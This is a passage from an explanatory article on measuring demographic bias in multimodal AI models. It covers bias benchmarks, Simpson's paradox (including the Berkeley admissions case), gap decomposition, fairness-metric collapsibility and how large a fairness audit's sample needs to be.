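| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −4 | −6 | +3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −1 | −10 | +20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1 | +4 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3 | +1 | +9 |

For four of the models, the gap favours women with a related picture or no picture, and men with a blank one. Some of these changes are small, but Janus-Pro's gap moves 30 points towards men when a blank picture is added, even though the blank picture gives no information about the characters. An auditor would therefore find that the related picture moves Janus-Pro's gap 21 points towards women if the baseline is a blank picture, but 9 points towards men if the baseline is no picture.

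### The same people in words and in pictures

*Melange* makes the comparison between words and pictures directly, and it includes models released in 2026. Its scenarios also come from BBQ, and its scores are shares of neutral answers:

| Model | Released | Text only | Image only | Image and neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
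| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2026 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

All 23 models were less fair with pictures, by 0.29 on average. The 2026 models all lost at least as much fairness as Qwen2.5-VL-72B. One of the two Qwen3.6 models lost three times as much as the other, although they come from the same release. The paper suggests that the worse model's sparse design, in which only part of the network processes each token, caused the larger loss. But the paper also found that InternVL3.5's sparse 30B model lost only 0.13, while the non-sparse 38B model lost 0.53.

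When the researchers asked seven of the models which person in a picture had a given attribute, such as looking wealthier, each was right more than 90% of the time, so misreading the pictures doesn't explain the loss. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 93% of the time but gave a neutral answer to only 8% of the bias questions.

When models chose a person, they followed the stereotype in 85% of cases with text and 73% with pictures. But they chose a person about half the time with pictures, compared with about a fifth with text. Combining these averages suggests that stereotyped answers roughly doubled with pictures, from about 18% of all answers to 36%, a much larger rise than in MultiBBQ.

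The wording of the answer options may explain part of the difference between the text and picture results. In *Melange*'s text-only test, the options name the groups, while in the picture tests they are "left" and "right". Developers train models to be careful with questions about groups, and a phrase such as "the Black man" may trigger that caution more reliably than a photograph does. If so, the underlying stereotype could be the same in both tests, with the safeguard working less reliably on pictures.

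*Edu-MMBias* (2026) supports this explanation. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, showed negligible bias when it read descriptions of people but much more when it saw images, especially for race, health and socioeconomic status. The paper calls images a "backdoor" around safety training on text. If this is right, the language model already contained the bias, and adding images exposed it.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) also found that adding pictures usually lowered scores on its bias questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 29 points, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 13, and the reasoning version of the Qwen model lost 34. InternVL3 changed little or improved slightly, possibly because it responds cautiously to any picture of a person. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total fairness of all 28 models on MultiBBQ, so a good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

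### Tracing bias through older models

Researchers studied how text and image bias interact before multimodal chatbots were common. In *Worst of Both Worlds*, Srinivasan and Bisk (2022) examined VL-BERT, a 2020 model that processes words and image regions together. They used sentence templates with a missing word and compared the probabilities the model assigned to different completions. VL-BERT often favoured a gender stereotype over an accurate description of the picture. The inputs in this test conflict, because the picture supports one word and the stereotype learned in training supports another.

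Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, went further and estimated how much each modality contributes. They studied GLIP, a 2022 model that finds objects in a photograph from a written list of categories. For each type of object, they compared how often the model wrongly reported it in photographs of men and of women, then added up the differences:

bias = sum over objects of |false-positive rate for men − false-positive rate for women|

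On the COCO photographs, the total was 1.43 across 66 types of object, or about 2 percentage points each. Masking the people in the photographs reduced the total by 33%, and replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15%.

They then used causal mediation analysis to trace these effects through the model. The direct effect is the change in bias when the researchers alter the input but keep one component, such as the image encoder, in its original state. The indirect effect is the change in bias when they leave the input alone but set that component to the state it would have had with the altered input. The indirect effect through the image encoder was about 53% of the effect of masking the people.

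Weng and colleagues changed the image and text encoders together and found that both contribute to bias in the same direction, so they can't offset each other. They therefore recommend reducing bias in the image encoder first, where blurring gender information reduced it by 22%, compared with 8% for the text encoder.

How much of the bias comes from the image and how much from the text depends on the task. GLIP's text input is mostly a list of objects, so it contains little information about gender, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably reduced the text's share of the bias. Masking removes much more than gender, including clothes and posture. On a second, smaller dataset, the total bias was 0.76, and masking lowered it by only 0.10. Randomly dividing photographs of the same gender into two halves gave a "bias" of 0.34 to 0.38, so chance could account for a sizeable part of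 the total.

### When one modality dominates

A model that closely follows one modality should have a fused gap close to that modality's. For example, if the text gap is +6, the image gap is −4, and the text has 90% of the weight, averaging gives a fused gap of +5.

Many researchers report that text dominates. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that vision-language models often favor cues in the wording over what the picture shows. *MaLoRA* (2025) traces the imbalance to the language model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the others. Image tokens differ from the word tokens the mechanism was originally trained on, which affects how much attention they receive.

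Adding a modality doesn't necessarily correct an imbalance between modalities. In a workshop position paper, *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested emotion classification in two 2025 models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n. They found that multimodal inputs could strengthen the dominance of one modality and that the errors followed regular patterns. The experiment concerned emotions, so it doesn't show what happens to gaps between demographic groups.

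Measuring dominance is also difficult. *When Language Overrules* (2025) divides the average attention that a text token receives by the average for an image token, so a value above 1 means that text dominates. If 100 text tokens receive 60% of the attention and 100 image tokens receive 40%, the index is 1.5. If a sharper version of the same picture has 6,400 tokens that still receive 40% in total, the index rises to 96.

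*Diagnosing the Curse* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this flaw and proposes a measure that accounts for the number of tokens and gives more weight to the layers of the network that contribute to correct answers. On Qwen2.5-VL, with pictures from 112 to 896 pixels wide, the new measure removed the false rise in text dominance.

Even a good measure of attention doesn't show which modality a group gap comes from, and *When Language Overrules* warns that its indices aren't causal. The MultiBBQ scores provide a rough check on behaviour. In 14 models, the score with both inputs fell between the image-only score and the score with text and a blank picture. It was closer to the image-only score in eight of these models and closer to the blank-picture score in six. The blank-picture scores have the problems described above, but this comparison gives no sign that text generally dominates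 when these models make biased choices.

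## How can pooling cases reverse a measured disparity?

A gap between two groups measured on a whole test set combines many kinds of case, such as posts with and without a picture, or easier and harder questions. If the groups are spread differently across these kinds of case, the overall gap can be larger than the gap in any of them, or favour the opposite group. This effect is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces similar observations back to 1899.

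A stratum is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as posts that contain an image. In a Simpson reversal, the extreme form of Simpson's paradox, the gap has the same direction in every stratum but the opposite direction when the strata are pooled.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley received 12,763 complete applications for graduate study in the fall of 1973. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that Berkeley had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if it had admitted men and women at the same rate.

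Faculty in each department made most of the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the disparity. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a total shortfall of 64 men.

The explanation lay in where people applied. Women were almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted more women tended to reject more applicants of both sexes. Two invented departments from the paper show the effect:

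| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 50 of 150 (33%) | 150 of 450 (33%) |
| Both departments | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |

Neither department has a gap, but pooling them produces a gap of 7 points because most men applied to the department that was easier to get into. The gap would disappear if men and women applied to the two departments in the same proportions, or if both departments admitted the same share of applicants.

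To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate, then added up the results. This gave 1,433 expected admissions. Berkeley had admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

Such a total can still conceal discrimination. If machismatics had admitted 50 too few women and social warfare 50 too many, the total would show no bias. Testing departments one at a time, however, can make chance results look like bias. The result for the department most biased against women would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000, but the chance of finding at least one result this extreme among 85 departments is about 6%.

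Berkeley is a famous example of the paradox but not a strict reversal, because the departments didn't all favour the same sex. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) gives a strict example from 1970s Canada. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking families both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer across Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The pooled figures reverse because families were smaller in Quebec, where 85% of French-speaking families lived but only 6% of English-speaking ones.

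### Splitting a gap in two

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two groups' rates. One part comes from differences within the strata. The other, the composition effect, comes from the groups being spread differently across the strata. If a stratum's share is the proportion of a group's cases that fall in it, then:

gap = sum of [average share × (rate for A − rate for B)] + sum of [(share for A − share for B) × average rate]

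Each sum runs over the strata, and each average is halfway between the values for A and B.

A hypothetical moderation system screens posts from two groups of users. The table covers only harmless posts, so every flag is a false positive.

| | Text-only posts | Posts with images | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate for A | 4% | 12% | 5.6% |
| False-positive rate for B | 3% | 10% | 7.9% |
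| Share of A's posts | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of B's posts | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Group B fares better on both kinds of post but worse overall. The system makes about three times as many mistakes on posts with images, and B posts far more of them. The gap of 5.6 − 7.9 = −2.3 points splits as follows:

1. **Within strata:** The average share is 55% for text-only posts and 45% for posts with images. A's rate is 1 point higher on the first and 2 points higher on the second, so this part is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = +1.45 points.
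2. **Composition:** A's share of text-only posts is 50 points higher than B's, and their average false-positive rate is 3.5%, which contributes +1.75. A's share of posts with images is 50 points lower, and their average rate is 11%, which contributes −5.5. The sum is −3.75 points.

Averaging the shares is a convention. The part within strata would be +1.2 points with A's shares as the weights and +1.7 with B's. The choice of weights can't change its sign, because A has the higher rate in both strata.

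When the strata disagree, the weights matter much more. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments:

| Department | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
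| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% |

Kitagawa's formula splits the 14-point gap in favour of men into about −3.5 points from admission rates within departments, which favoured women overall, and +17.7 points from differences in which departments men and women applied to. A University of Pennsylvania calculation that weights each department by its total number of applicants gives adjusted admission rates of 43% for women and 39% for men.

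But the size of women's lead depends on how the departments are weighted. If both sexes had applied to departments in the proportions men did, women's admission rate would have been 7 points higher than men's. If both had applied in the proportions women did, the two rates would have been practically equal at 30%. The difference comes mainly from department A, where women did far better than men but only 108 women applied, and those women may have been unusually strong candidates. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified, which they considered false in general.

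### When fusion can reverse a gap

When posts are pooled, each post belongs to one stratum, and a group's posting habits determine how much weight each stratum gets in that group's overall result. A late-fusion screen instead averages a text score and an image score for each applicant, with weights that the system sets.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that if A's rate is higher than B's in every stratum, pooling cannot reverse the disparity when both sides use the same weights. With different weights, a reversal is possible only if B's highest rate exceeds A's lowest. The moderation example meets this condition because B's 10% on posts with images exceeds A's 4% on text. If B's rates were 3% and 10% but A's were 11% and 12%, no mix of posts could put B's overall rate above A's.

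The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* has a medical example that meets the condition. Recovery rates with and without treatment were about 61% and 57% for men, and about 44% and 40% for women. Both sexes recovered more often with treatment, but untreated men recovered more often than treated women. If 90% of treated patients were women and 90% of untreated patients were men, the overall recovery rates would be about 46% with treatment and 55% without.

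Gong and Meng's algebra also applies to fusion, which they don't discuss, with modalities in place of strata. If one group has the higher average score in both modalities, a late-fusion system that gives everyone the same weights can't reverse that gap. The gap in selection rates may still reverse, because selection rates also depend on the spread of the scores and the cut-off.

Gated fusion has no such guarantee, because its weights can differ between groups. Suppose the gate relies mostly on images for group A and mostly on text for group B:

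| | Average text score | Average image score | Weight on text | Average fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Group B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

B leads by 0.02 in each modality but trails by 0.08 after fusion. Kitagawa's formula splits A's 0.08 lead into −0.02 from the scores and +0.10 from the weights. The weights matter this much because image scores are higher than text scores in both groups. If a developer rescaled the scores before fusion so that A averaged 0.50 and B averaged 0.52 in both modalities, these weights could no longer reverse the gap.

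Missing modalities can have the same effect. Suppose a screen gives text and image equal weight, but uses the text score alone when an applicant supplies no photograph. Suppose also that the average scores are those above, that 70% of A and 20% of B supply a photograph, and that within each group the average text score is the same with or without one. A's fused average is then 0.57 and B's is 0.54, even though B leads by 0.02 both among applicants with photographs and among those without, which are ordinary strata.

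Even equal average weights are not enough if the gate responds to the scores themselves. Within a group, the exact formula is:

average fused score = average weight × average text score + (1 − average weight) × average image score + covariance of the weight with (text score − image score)

"Weight" here means the weight on text. The covariance is positive when the gate tends to favour whichever score is higher. Suppose half of group A score 0.8 on text and 0.4 on images, the other half score the reverse, and everyone in group B scores 0.62 on both. A's average score is then 0.02 below B's in each modality. If the gate puts 75% of the weight on the higher score, everyone in A gets a fused score of 0.70, which is 0.08 above B's 0.62. A's average weight on text is 50%, so if B's is also 50%, comparing average weights would show no difference between the groups.

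### Which figure is right?

The pooled and separate figures in the moderation example are both calculated correctly. Choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose, as a well-known pair of medical examples shows. *Causal inference*, a review of a textbook, gives a version in which a drug appears to reduce survival overall but improves it among men and among women. Gender affects both who takes the drug and who survives, so the separate results are the right ones.

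The second story has the same numbers, but the strata are high and low blood pressure after treatment. The overall result is right in this case because the drug can lower blood pressure, so comparing patients who ended up with the same blood pressure leaves out part of the drug's effect.

Pearl gives a general rule, the back-door criterion. An analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To estimate the effect of X on Y, stratifying by a single variable Z is correct if:

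1. X does not affect Z, directly or through other variables.
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

In the drug example, gender passes both tests because the drug can't change it and it affects treatment and survival. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first test because the drug can change it.

Timing alone doesn't determine whether to stratify by a variable, because one that precedes the treatment can still be a common effect of two other causes. Stratifying by a common effect creates associations where none existed. If you toss two coins and keep only the results with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other, although neither coin influenced the other. Hernán and colleagues explained in 2011 that one of Simpson's examples, about a deck of cards, has this structure. Simpson preferred the pooled table in that example,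 but the separate tables in another about treating men and women.

In the moderation example, X is the user's group, Y is a false flag and Z is whether the post has an image. Suppose the auditors drew most of A's posts from a discussion forum and most of B's from a photo-sharing forum, although both groups use both forums in the same way. The choice of forum then affected both which group a sampled post came from and whether it had an image. The composition effect of −3.75 points comes from the sampling, and the auditors should remove it by comparing posts of the same kind. This leaves a gap of +1.45 points, which means A is worse off.

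Now suppose the sample is representative and B's users really do post more images, perhaps because the app handles their script badly and they share screenshots of text instead. Posting images is then a step between belonging to group B and receiving a false flag, much as blood pressure was a step between the drug and survival. The company chose to run a system that wrongly flags about one in nine harmless posts with images, and B's users bear most of the harm. The pooled gap of −2.3 points measures that harm, and adjusting for images would remove it from the audit.

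The gap within strata still measures something narrower, whether the system treats similar posts differently depending on who wrote them, and here A is treated worse. The two problems have different remedies. If the company lowered the error rates for posts with images to match those for text, B's overall disadvantage would disappear, but A would still face a 4% false-positive rate compared with B's 3%.

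Responsibility also differs between the two cases. At Berkeley, each department decided on its own applicants, which is a good reason to judge departments separately. Bickel and colleagues still didn't conclude that women had equal opportunities, because they thought upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields, often ones that required less mathematics. A moderation company runs the system on both kinds of post, so it can't assign responsibility to separate departments.

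### Labels as strata

The same choice underlies a dispute over fairness metrics. The earlier hiring screen with equal error rates selected 56% of men and 38% of women because a larger share of the men were qualified. If applicants are stratified by qualification, there is no gap within either stratum, so the whole 18-point gap is a composition effect.

Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, use the similarity to Simpson's paradox to defend equalised odds over demographic parity. Equalised odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates, while demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Their argument depends on the labels being unbiased. If past raters marked women down, the discrimination works through the label "qualified", and stratifying by that label hides the penalty. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*,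 make a similar objection to using arrests as labels, as in the earlier policing example.

Strata can also be too coarse. In the moderation example, A's false-positive rate on posts with images was 2 points higher than B's. Suppose those posts were either memes, with a 15% false-positive rate for both groups, or ordinary photographs, with a 5% rate for both. If memes were 70% of A's posts with images and 50% of B's, the overall rates would be the 12% and 10% in the table. The gap within this stratum would then be another composition effect rather than unequal treatment.

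Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a related result about decisions. They assume that merit depends only on an applicant's features, but that fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that give high merit. If a college ignores admissions essays, for example, it groups together applicants whose essays differ in quality. Group membership then helps predict the quality of the unread essays, so a college that wants accurate predictions has a reason to use it against the disadvantaged group, which it would not have if it read the essays.

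Finer strata don't necessarily bring an analyst closer to the truth, though. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. Each adjustment reverses the previous result, and the analyst can decide when to stop adjusting only by knowing the causes.

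### Metrics that change without a difference in mix

Some metrics change when cases are pooled, even when both groups have the same mix of cases. The best-known is the odds ratio, the odds of selection in one group divided by the odds in the other. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) gives a medical example, which the table restates as hiring. Each group's applicants are split evenly between the two strata.

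| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate for A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Selection rate for B | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of rates | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

The odds ratio is 2.67 in both strata but 2.25 overall. The groups are spread identically across the strata, so this is not a composition effect. Statisticians call it non-collapsibility. It happens because a 20-point step multiplies the odds by more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The rates run from 20% to 40% in one stratum and from 60% to 80% in the other, while the pooled rates run from 40% to 60%, centered on 50%.

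A pooled odds ratio that matches the odds ratio in each stratum doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If some of B's applicants move so that 40% are in stratum 1 and 60% in stratum 2, B's pooled selection rate falls to 36% and the pooled odds ratio becomes 2.67, the same as in each stratum. But the two groups are now split differently between the strata, and the pooled difference in selection rates has grown from 20 points to 24.

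This matters to auditors who use logistic regression, which reports odds ratios. Adding a control variable can move the estimated gap away from zero even if the variable has the same distribution in each group. The new estimate measures the gap among similar applicants and the old one measures it among all applicants, so the change alone isn't evidence that the first estimate was biased. Equalised odds doesn't have this problem because it compares rates, not odds. A gap in average log-odds doesn't have it either, because it is a difference between two averages.

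Other fairness metrics behave as follows when both groups have the same mix of cases:

| Metric | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|
| Difference in selection rate or accuracy | A weighted average of the differences in the strata |
| Difference in false-positive rate | The same, if the mix of harmless cases is equal |
| Difference in true-positive rate | The same, if the mix of positive cases is equal |
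| Selection-rate ratio, same group on top | Between the lowest and highest ratios in the strata |
| Standardised gap | Can shrink towards zero |
| Difference in precision or F1 | Can appear without any gap in the strata |
| Difference in AUC | Can appear without any gap in the strata |

The standardised gap shrinks because pooling widens the spread of scores. If two equal strata each have a gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 10, the standardised gap is 0.20 in each. If the strata's average scores are 20 points apart, pooling them raises the standard deviation to about 14 and lowers the standardised gap to 0.14, although the raw gap is still 2 points.

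Pooling causes a different problem for precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful. Its denominator is the number of posts the model flags, so the model itself influences how much each stratum counts. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* that precision, recall and F1 are each a ratio of two sums, so the score for a whole dataset generally differs from the average of the scores for its parts. Accuracy is an exception because every case adds exactly one to the denominator.

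Suppose that for both groups, A and B, 90% of flags on text-only posts and 50% of flags on posts with images are correct, and that each group posts equal numbers of the two types. If the system flags 10% of each type from A, its precision for A is 70%. If it flags 10% of B's text-only posts but 30% of B's posts with images, its precision for B is 60%. This 10-point gap would remain even if auditors matched the two groups' posts perfectly by type.

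AUC compares pairs of cases, and pooling two strata adds pairs with one case from each stratum. A model that gives every image post the same high score and every text post the same low score has an AUC of 0.5 within each stratum, no better than chance. Suppose half of a group's posts have images, and 80% of its image posts are harmful compared with 20% of its text posts. The pooled AUC for that group is 0.80. In another group with the same mix of posts, where half of each kind are harmful, the pooled AUC is 0.5. The pooled figures differ by 0.30 even though the model performs at chance within each stratum for both groups.

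## What should a fairness audit of a multimodal model measure?

A gap between groups across the whole test set could come from the text model, the image model, the rule that combines them or the mix of cases. An auditor needs five measurements to separate these causes. Before making any of them, the auditor should write down the groups, the metric, the kinds of case to examine separately and the threshold the system uses in practice.

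1. Measure the signed gap for the text model, the image model and the fused model on the same cases, at the deployed threshold. This detects amplification, and it also detects two skewed models that happen to offset each other.
2. Within each group, count how often the two models err on the same people, and compare this with the overlap that the group's error rates would produce by chance. This detects gaps that come from the combining rule, as when two classifiers with equal selection rates overlap more for men than for women.
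3. Measure how much the system relies on each modality for each group. In a gated system, this means the average weights and whether the gate favours the higher score. In other systems, it means removing one modality and recording how each group's results change. This detects a system that reads one group's photographs and another group's text. A blank picture can itself shift a model's answers, so the auditor should try more than one replacement.
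4. Report results separately for text-only, image-only and combined inputs, and for people who lack a modality. This detects a fallback rule that penalises the group with fewer photographs.
5. Split the pooled gap into the part within strata and the composition effect. This detects Simpson reversals.

Removing a modality can reveal a problem that is hidden when the audit measures only the gap between groups in the combined model's results. Suppose a screening model selects 10% of men and 10% of women. Without the photographs, it selects 10% of men and 14% of women. The photographs lowered women's selection rate by 4 percentage points, and an advantage elsewhere in their applications offset this.

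An outside auditor who can only submit cases and read the decisions can remove inputs, compare input types and split the gap, but can't measure the unimodal gaps or the error correlation. None of the five measurements detects biased labels, so at least some test cases need labels from another source.

### How many cases an audit needs

To compare the true-positive rates of two groups, p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs about this many positive cases in each group:

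cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does. Suppose a moderation audit covers two genders, four ethnic groups and three input types, which makes 24 cells:

| True-positive rates | Harmful posts per cell | Across 24 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 4,700 |
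| 90% and 85% | 680 | 16,400 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 | 92,000 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 | 354,000 |

Halving the gap that an audit must detect roughly quadruples the number of harmful posts it needs. If 5% of posts are harmful, finding 92,000 of them in a random sample means labelling about 1.8 million posts.

Testing many cells also produces false findings. The 24 cells allow 12 comparisons of men with women. If the system has no gap anywhere, the chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 lowers the overall risk to about 5%, but it raises the number of posts needed to detect the 2-point gap from 3,800 per cell to about 6,700, or 161,000 in total.

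### Partial pooling

Few test sets come close to this size. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients. Auditors often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

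Partial pooling instead estimates each group's result from its own data and from the other groups' data. One simple version, which the paper uses for comparison, is:

estimate = overall average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (group's own result − overall average)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own result, and τ² is the variance of the true results across groups, like the between-study variance in a random-effects meta-analysis. Suppose the average true-positive rate is 90%, τ is 3 percentage points, and the system detects 19 of one group's 25 positive cases, or 76%. With so few cases, σ is about 6 points, so the group's own result gets a weight of 0.2 and the estimate is 87%. With 2,500 cases and the same 76% rate, the weight is 0.96 and the estimate is 76.5%.

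Herlihy and colleagues' own method is a regression that predicts each group's result from its gender, age band, ethnicity and exact combination of the three, along with clinical features such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. A penalty shrinks the contribution of each feature. With no penalty, the method returns the raw results, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. The method uses the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

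They tested this by drawing 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and comparing the estimates with the results for the full data. The regression and two simpler kinds of partial pooling came much closer to those results than the raw estimates did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing the standard intervals by 20% would take about 56% more data, so partial pooling reduces the data an audit needs, but detecting a 2-point gap still takes a large sample.

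Partial pooling improves accuracy by accepting some statistical bias. If the system really detects only 76% of the small group's cases, an estimate of 87% hides most of the harm. An auditor who uses partial pooling should therefore also publish the raw counts.

An audit should also base its sample size on the number of people, not the number of items. In a second test, Herlihy and colleagues analysed speech recognition errors on 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, race and gender appeared to interact, meaning that the error rate for Black men, for example, was not the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. When they averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although race and gender each still had an effect. Likewise, 3,800 harmful posts from 50 users are much weaker evidence than the same number from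 3,800 users.

### Searching for subgroups

An auditor who checks only a list of groups can miss a harmed group that isn't on it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. Yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. A moderation system could follow the same pattern with input types, wrongly flagging one community's pictures and another community's text.

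Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. To audit false positives, for example, the auditor trains a second model on the harmless cases to predict which ones the system flags, using only the protected attributes. If this model does better than chance, the attributes it uses describe a subgroup with an unusual false-positive rate. They prove that finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms can often find subgroups with bad rates in real data.

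Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the population. A 30-point gap for 1% of people scores 0.003, while a 1-point gap for 50% scores 0.005. This weighting keeps the search from focusing on tiny groups with extreme results, but a low score doesn't rule out serious harm to a small minority.

Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, so an unrestricted search for unfairly treated subgroups will always find one. They therefore restrict the search to subgroups with simple definitions. Auditors can also search one half of the data and test the findings on the other. If 1,000 subgroups have no real gap, about 50 will show a statistically significant one at the 5% level by chance, but only two or three of those will show one again in the second half.

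### Two misleading totals

Separating the cases is expensive, so it matters whether totals mislead in practice. In Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the total concealed a decline. They took three text-only language models from 2023 and 2024 and trained them on BBQ's gender questions to prefer correct answers. They then tested the models on the other kinds of question in BBQ, half of which are ambiguous. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The table shows the questions about physical appearance, with accuracy in per cent before and after training:

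| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 → 75.1 | 88.8 → 77.8 | 47.3 → 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 65.7 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 68.0 → 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5 → 80.7 | 88.1 → 85.7 | 66.9 → 75.6 |

All three models got better at answering when the text gave the answer and worse at declining when it didn't. The gain was larger than the loss, so overall accuracy rose. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability, while its overall accuracy rose in both categories.

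The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, but the result isn't a strict reversal, because the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions. Accuracy, like MultiBBQ's Fairness Score, penalises even guesses that don't follow a stereotype, so the drop in accuracy may overstate the growth in bias. The paper's significance tests need checking, since one of its p-values is 1.611 and a probability can't exceed 1. But drops of 11 and 14 points on nearly 800 questions are too large to be due to chance.

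A total can also create an apparent harm. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, exaggerates the gender imbalance of its training data. For 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation:

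amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But many training captions mention gender, while the prompts never do. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest. The amplification is zero when the generated pictures are compared only with training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, don't mention gender.

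The difference arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Leaving out such captions therefore removes a disproportionate number of the women in male-dominated jobs. Average amplification fell as the comparison became closer:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
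| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The same captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

Most of the apparent amplification was thus a composition effect, because the model's prompts came from one stratum and the training data from two. But matching doesn't change what users see, and someone who types a short prompt for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. The matched figure describes how the model treats its training data, while the unmatched figure is closer to the difference between that data and what users receive.

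### The case against automatic stratification

Dividing the data as finely as possible can reveal differences between groups that are hard to interpret, because even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

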